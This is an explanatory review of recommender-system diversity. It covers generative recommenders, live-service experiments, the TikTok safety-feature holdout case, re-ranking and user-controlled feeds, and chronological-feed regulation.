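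The studies also use different baselines. Yin and colleagues did not test a traditional recommender, so they do not show that generating codes makes popularity bias worse. Yang and colleagues' simulation offers some evidence that it can, since exposure on toys was much more concentrated under the generative models in the first round. Yin and colleagues also used fixed data, so they could not test whether the bias grows with retraining. In Yang and colleagues' closed-loop simulation, exposure generally became more concentrated under all four recommenders.

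Differences in the codes do not explain the contrast. LC-Rec and LETTER both heavily favoured head items, although LC-Rec's codes come from text, as TIGER's did in the main simulation, and LETTER's also use click patterns. Text-based codes cannot prevent popularity bias by themselves, because the model still learns which codes to generate from people's choices, which are mostly of popular items.

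Neither study isolates the effect of the foundation model's embeddings. TIGER differs from SASRec in how it represents items and in how it selects them, so its lower overlap between buyers could come from either difference. The comparison of text-based and click-based codes comes closer to isolating the effect, but it examined the variety of the codes rather than of the products that buyers saw.

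### What live services have measured

Few tests on live services report how varied people's recommendations were.

YouTube provides the most direct evidence of wider exposure. *PLUM* (2025) describes a recommender built by adapting a pre-trained language model to generate codes that identify videos. YouTube counted how many different videos accounted for 95% of the times each recommender's suggestions were shown. PLUM's count was 2.6 times as high as an older embedding-based model's in one comparison and 13.2 times as high in another. Users reacted in broadly similar ways to the two models' recommendations.

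This increase suggests that generative recommenders don't always concentrate attention on hits. But the count pools all viewers' recommendations, so each viewer could still get videos on only one subject. It also covers each model's suggestions rather than the whole feed, because YouTube added PLUM's candidates to those from its existing system. PLUM and the older model also differ in several ways, so the embeddings may not explain the whole increase.

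*Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (Mei, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on the online radio service Pandora that came closer to measuring the variety each listener hears. For 30 days, the service randomly divided 10 million listeners between its existing recommender and one that used codes based on audio and information such as genre and release year. The new recommender repeated tracks significantly less often, while total listening time hardly changed. The number of different songs per station rose most among very light and very heavy listeners.

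On internet radio, the service chooses what people hear, so less repetition is a change in exposure, but it does not show that people heard a wider range of styles. The researchers had also used the memory saved by the codes to double the model's embeddings from 60 to 120 numbers, which may have contributed to the drop in repetition. In tests on past data, the model was about as accurate with random codes as with content-based ones once it also had each song's artist and genre. If the same was true of variety, some of the benefit may have come from songs sharing codes rather than from what the codes meant.

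Spotify tested a language model that generates codes for podcast episodes from their titles and descriptions. D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026) report in *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* that the model raised listening to shows outside people's recent habits by up to 5.4% and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. They counted a show as outside someone's habits if the person had listened to it for less than ten minutes in the previous 28 days.

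A true-crime fan who starts another true-crime podcast would count as a success by this definition, even though the subjects they listen to have not become more varied. Spotify also trained the model to recommend shows outside people's habits and could instruct it to favour familiar or unfamiliar ones, so the gain may come more from this goal than from the embeddings. The test does show that a recommender with content-based codes can lead people to shows they have not heard before if its designers set that goal.

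The Chinese shopping app Dewu used a language model to guess at interests a person had not yet shown. Its system infers up to 16 such interests from a person's searches over 30 days and retrieves 40 items for each. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that 26.5% of the items from this source were novel, compared with 14.2% of what the control group saw. The share for the app's other sources also rose, to 16.2%, which the researchers attribute to those sources learning from people's reactions to the new items. If so, a feedback loop can spread variety as well as reduce it. However, two measures of diversity rose by only about 0.2%, and the test concerned the guessed interests rather than embeddings.

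In the Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations became less concentrated on the most popular titles. Netflix introduced new embeddings during the test, but it also changed the model's design, the weight given to different user actions and the rankers for particular parts of the app. The experiment cannot show which of these changes reduced the concentration.

Li and colleagues report that adding approximate content embeddings to YouTube's home page ranking model raised satisfied engagement by 0.28% among new users, more than three times the gain across the site. The estimate for new users is imprecise, and it measures engagement rather than variety.

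No published field experiment appears to have changed only the foundation-model embeddings and measured both the variety of each person's recommendations and their overlap with other people's. Evidence from live systems suggests that recommenders that use item content can spread exposure over more items, but it does not show whether each user sees a wider range of subjects.

### One idea of similarity on many services

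A click-based embedding reflects the behaviour of one service's users. If several services used the same foundation model instead, they might all treat the same items as similar and have the same blind spots.

Wang and colleagues give an example of such a blind spot. The text embedding's closest matches for *Real Steel*, a film about boxing robots, included *Iron Man*, *Man of Steel* and *Heavy Metal*, apparently because of their titles. The click-based recommender matched it with *Pacific Rim* and *Transformers*, which also feature giant robots. If every film service used the text embedding without correction, someone who liked *Real Steel* would run into the same mistake on all of them, and switching services would be less likely to help them escape a narrow feed.

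Developers already appear to draw on a small number of models. Spotify's text model follows the design of BGE-M3, the model Wang and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues' simulated buyers and Yin and colleagues' recommenders both use versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

Services that share a design can still have different embeddings. D'Amico and colleagues trained Spotify's text model further on podcast data, and many services adjust content embeddings to fit their own users' clicks. Such adjustments should make services differ more. None of the studies described here compares recommendations across services, so the size of this risk is unknown. Music services would be good for measuring it because their catalogues overlap heavily. Researchers could give several services the same listening history and check whether their recommendations become more alike after they adopt similar foundation models.

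## Ways to change the feed and what they cost

The simplest way to make a feed more varied is to re-rank the items the recommender has already found.

### Trading relevance for variety

A standard formula for this is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998 for search results and document summaries. The system fills the list one place at a time. For each place, it gives every remaining item this score and picks the highest:

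score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

Engineers set λ between 0 and 1. At 1 only relevance counts, and lower values penalise repetition more heavily.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the system has to choose three of four videos. Two are pasta recipes with a similarity of 0.9 to each other. A bread recipe has a similarity of 0.5 to each pasta recipe, and a bicycle repair video has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the other three.

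| Video | Relevance | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta recipe A | 0.90 | already chosen | already chosen |
| Pasta recipe B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Bread recipe | 0.80 | 0.41 | already chosen |
| Bicycle repair | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Ranking by relevance alone would select the two pasta recipes and the bread. The formula replaces the second pasta recipe with the bicycle video, which lowers the total relevance by 11%, from 2.58 to 2.30. The user's actual loss may be smaller, because someone who has just watched one pasta recipe may have little use for another. Both pasta recipes would stay if λ were 0.9.

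The result also depends on how the system measures similarity, and re-ranking cannot add a bicycle video if candidate generation found only recipes.

### The feature TikTok withheld from a test group

In 2021 TikTok introduced a feature to stop users from seeing too many videos of one category in a row, because some videos are harmless on their own but riskier when users see many of them, according to 24matins' *Le Sénat américain enquête sur les tests de sécurité de TikTok* (2026). The feature's aim resembles that of the formula above, though TikTok may have used a very different rule.

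TikTok withheld the feature from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to test whether it reduced time spent on the platform. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) attributes this to a confidential TikTok document that Bloomberg first reported on in August 2026.

In a letter to TikTok published by Senator Blackburn's office, two US senators quote a document reviewing the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had put Nasca in a "backtest" the month before his death, so its "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design". Of the 7,563 videos Nasca viewed in the last two weeks, 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles. About 10% broke TikTok's own rules on normalising suicide or self-harm, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding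 of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026).

These figures describe a very narrow feed, but they cannot show what Nasca would have seen with the feature on. The videos that broke the rules also suggest a separate failure, because a feature that only spaces out similar videos would not have removed them.

When Bloomberg asked about the document, TikTok said it continued to invest in safety, including teams that remove content that breaks its rules. In October, New York's attorney general added the test to an existing lawsuit and accused TikTok of making these users' experience "less safe by design". Carville and Mekelburg report that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests may have "continued to receive the original experience". The company denied that this made the platform less safe for them and said it regularly tests new features, as most companies do.

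TikTok's test was a form of holdout. Without a comparison group, a company may keep a safety feature that doesn't work. But the case for withholding a feature is weaker if the company already has good reason to think it protects people, and weaker still if the test is mainly meant to find out whether the feature reduces use. TikTok could also have left minors out of the test group.

The two sides may disagree partly because they are using different baselines. People in the test group were no worse off than before the feature existed, but if the feature worked, they were less protected than everyone else. The best evidence would be a comparison of how much distressing content the test group and everyone else saw.

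### Adding unfamiliar items

If nearly all the candidates are alike, the system has to explore to find different ones. The difficulty is choosing which of the millions of unfamiliar items to try.

Only 6.2% of what people see in the short-video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, comes from categories they have not seen recently. In *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), Taobao's engineers describe a way to raise that share using videos that the ranking model has already scored but the service would normally discard. The model scores hundreds of videos per request, and the feed shows only a few.

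Taobao's system works as follows:

1. After each request, it saves up to 200 of the highest-scoring videos that the user did not see.
2. It collects these over 30 days.
3. It keeps only videos from categories the user has not seen for a set period, which was 15 days in the tests.
4. At the next request, it adds up to 1,000 of them to the candidates, and the usual ranking model chooses among them all.

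The engineers tested this against the existing feed for more than a week, with 5% to 10% of traffic in each test group. They also tried collecting videos for only one day, and adding random videos from unfamiliar categories instead of high-scoring ones.

| Candidates added | New categories users encountered | Video views |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring, from 30 days | +3.47% | +0.36% (not significant) |
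| High-scoring, from one day | +0.55% (not significant) | +0.02% (not significant) |
| Random | +0.12% (not significant) | −0.17% (not significant) |

With the full system, people watched 2.62% more videos to the end, so the extra variety did not visibly reduce engagement. The online service needed only 0.15% more processing and 0.53% more memory.

Fan and colleagues blame the failure of random insertion on the ranking model's poor predictions for unfamiliar items. In Taobao's logs, the model predicted 4% more clicks than occurred for familiar categories and 15% more for unfamiliar ones. When engineers raised the scores of unfamiliar items, the overestimate grew to 24%. Users would therefore see videos that the model scored highly but that disappointed them.

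This may not be the whole explanation. If the model had overrated the random videos enough to show many of them, people should have seen many more new categories, even if they disliked the videos. The number of new categories barely changed, which suggests that the model ranked most of the random videos too low to show, or showed them in place of other unfamiliar videos. The test is therefore weak evidence about the effects of putting random videos directly into the feed, as Kuaishou did to measure the bias in its logs.

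The benefits also went mainly to the most active users, who needed them least. Their share of unfamiliar content rose by 8.91 percentage points. The share did not rise for the least active users, who generate too few requests to build up a stock of unseen videos. The method also depends on the old model's scores, so a video that the model wrongly scores low will stay hidden.

### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

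A service can also explore by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the service added a late-night bonus to the clips' scores for a random 10% of users, and removed it for each user once they had received one clip. The clips raised late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%.

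The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a clip. After the campaign, the first group's overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and its late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

#### How the campaign could have become training data

Suppose a video needs a score of 0.60 to enter a user's feed, and a celebrity clip scores 0.55. The system never shows the clip, so it gets no data on whether the user would watch it. A bonus of 0.10 gets the clip into the feed, and the user watches to the end. Retraining then moves the user's embedding towards celebrity videos and other videos their fans watch. Such videos can then reach 0.60 without the bonus.

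Changes in the feed give this account some support. The categories that gained the most after the campaign were those that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before it. Games, for example, made up 3.9% of recommendations before the campaign and averaged about 4.1% for eight weeks afterwards.

#### Other explanations

Novelty alone would not explain the results, because interest in a single clip should fade within days and not affect how often the service recommends games.

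The evidence counts against the main cause being that the clips acted as advertisements and increased people's interest in celebrities. The researchers separated what the service recommended from how much of it people watched. Recommendations shifted towards categories related to celebrities. People also watched a larger share of what the service recommended, but this increase was not clearly greater in those categories. The researchers could not rule out that the campaign made people like the app more in general. However, that should also have increased viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign did not affect directly, and this viewing stayed the same.

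Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation. A week of later nights could make staying up feel normal, and the effect on late-night use declined gradually, from about 14% to 3.6%, as it might if a habit were fading. The researchers argue against habit because it would repeat people's old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed across many categories. But if people watch more games and animation at night, staying up later would change the mix even if the recommender had learned nothing new.

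Two other results fit the training-data explanation poorly. After the campaign, the share of recommendations for celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.58% of its previous level, compared with 3.89% for games and 3.03% for astrology. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had already seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated changes were larger for this group, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference.

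The service assigned users at random, so there is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but weaker evidence of why. To isolate the effect of retraining, the service could have shown the clips to another group and kept that group's reactions out of the training data.

### Letting people describe the feed they want

Another option is to ask users what to show. Princeton's Bonsai, which El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) built for the social network Bluesky, lets people describe a feed in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of rules about what to include or leave out, and the user can edit both. The system gathers posts from those sources and uses a language model to score each one against the rules. The user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order.

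Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for at least a week and built 36 feeds. Twenty of the feeds combined two or more topics, and 15 had instructions to filter out or reduce something, such as outrage or posts about the United States. Participants said they found posts they would otherwise have missed. One appreciated being able to like or reply to a post without worrying that the feed would fill up with similar ones.

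Bonsai's main drawback was the effort it took participants to work out what they wanted and put it into words, which was difficult for things like a sense of humour. They asked the system to rebuild their feeds 103 times in total. One participant felt uncomfortable writing rules that would create an echo chamber, despite believing that ordinary feeds created one anyway. Bonsai also made mistakes. El Malki and colleagues had people check posts from 14 of the feeds. These reviewers rated 70% of the posts as relevant, 16% as irrelevant and 7% as posts that the user's own instructions should have excluded.

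The study had no comparison group and relied mainly on interviews, so it does not show whether these feeds were more varied than people's usual ones. A person who asks for less politics may get a narrower feed and be pleased with it. Milli and colleagues found in their simulation that ranking by what people say they want can remove views from the other side.

Simpler controls take less work. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for how much their searches, age or friends' activity influenced recommendations. Participants liked having more control, but they didn't try the sliders on a real feed. Most people might never touch them, in which case the default settings would matter much more than the available choices.

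### Ranking for less hostility

Researchers can also test a different ranking without a platform's permission, using a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on screen. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025) reports a week-long experiment with 1,256 users of X before the 2024 US election. The extension moved posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down the feed. The experiment showed that less exposure to such posts could reduce affective polarization by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

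A larger experiment tested whether this would last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of US adults for up to six months around the same election. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their normal feeds, and the rest each got one of five alternatives:

- a feed that raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
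- the same feed, but with insults and outrage moved down
- a feed that replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- a feed that replaced political posts with ones a language model expected people in both parties to value
- a feed with extra news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum

The table gives the average effect of the five alternatives.

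| Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings towards the two parties (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of good experiences on social media | −0.038 standard deviations |

The fall in polarization is about the size of the average US increase over two and a half years. It came partly from participants feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would regard as an improvement. The effect was only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If nothing had changed and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The finding is more believable because the estimated effect was in the same direction for all five alternatives and the earlier experiment on X found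 a similar effect.

Stray and colleagues conclude from the increase on X that a less divisive feed need not conflict with a platform's business. This is uncertain because the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. Someone who disliked the altered Facebook feed could have switched to the phone app, and the study would have counted this as less time on Facebook. It would also have missed any change in phone use among people who spent longer on X.

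People reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the extra news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. These feeds may have removed or pushed down some posts that people valued. The feed that raised constructive posts and lowered hostile ones had no significant effect on people's experience and reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, almost as much as the news did. It looks like the best compromise of the five, though the differences between them may be due to chance.

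### Turning the ranking off

A chronological feed uses no predictions. In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told journalists in Australia that when users switch to one, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction drops sharply. He attributed this to posts from companies, brands and publishers overwhelming the feed (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

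Constantin replies that Australian legislators regard engagement and time on the platform as the harm, so they want both to fall. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, also suggests that less scrolling might be good for society even if it is bad for platforms. This addresses Mosseri's point about engagement but not his point about satisfaction. If people enjoy a chronological feed much less, it is worse for them as well as for Instagram.

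People also used chronological feeds less in other tests, but the size of the drop varied. El Malki and colleagues note that Meta's own 2020 tests of partly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Those feeds kept some ranking, so a fully chronological feed might cause a larger drop. In Gauthier and colleagues' independent experiment on X, the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance.

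There is less independent evidence on satisfaction, and it does not show a sharp drop when ranking is removed. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better than chronological tweets, though removing ranking may reduce satisfaction more in a feed of photos and videos from friends.

Mosseri's point about publishers has some support, since news organisations also took up a larger share of the chronological feed on X. Constantin argues that Instagram's ranking encouraged professional accounts to post so often. Whatever the cause, a service could limit the problem without predicting engagement, for example by showing no more than two posts a day from each account.

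#### What the law requires

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The rule has applied to the first of these platforms since August 2023.

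The article does not require the alternative to be chronological, so a list of the most popular videos in a country could comply, although it would show everyone much the same thing. The alternative also does not have to be the default, and a user who never looks for the setting keeps the personalised feed.

Australia's draft Digital Duty of Care bill would go further by making platforms prompt users to turn ranking off, according to Constantin. Hutchinson describes the plan differently, saying users would have to opt in to algorithms. People who do nothing would keep their ranked feed under Constantin's version but get a chronological one under Hutchinson's. The bill was still out for consultation on 10 September 2026.

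Neither version would remove the accounts that people followed because the algorithm recommended them. But if enough Australians switched, researchers could see whether people who post mainly for an Australian audience began to post differently. The experiments on individual users could not show this.
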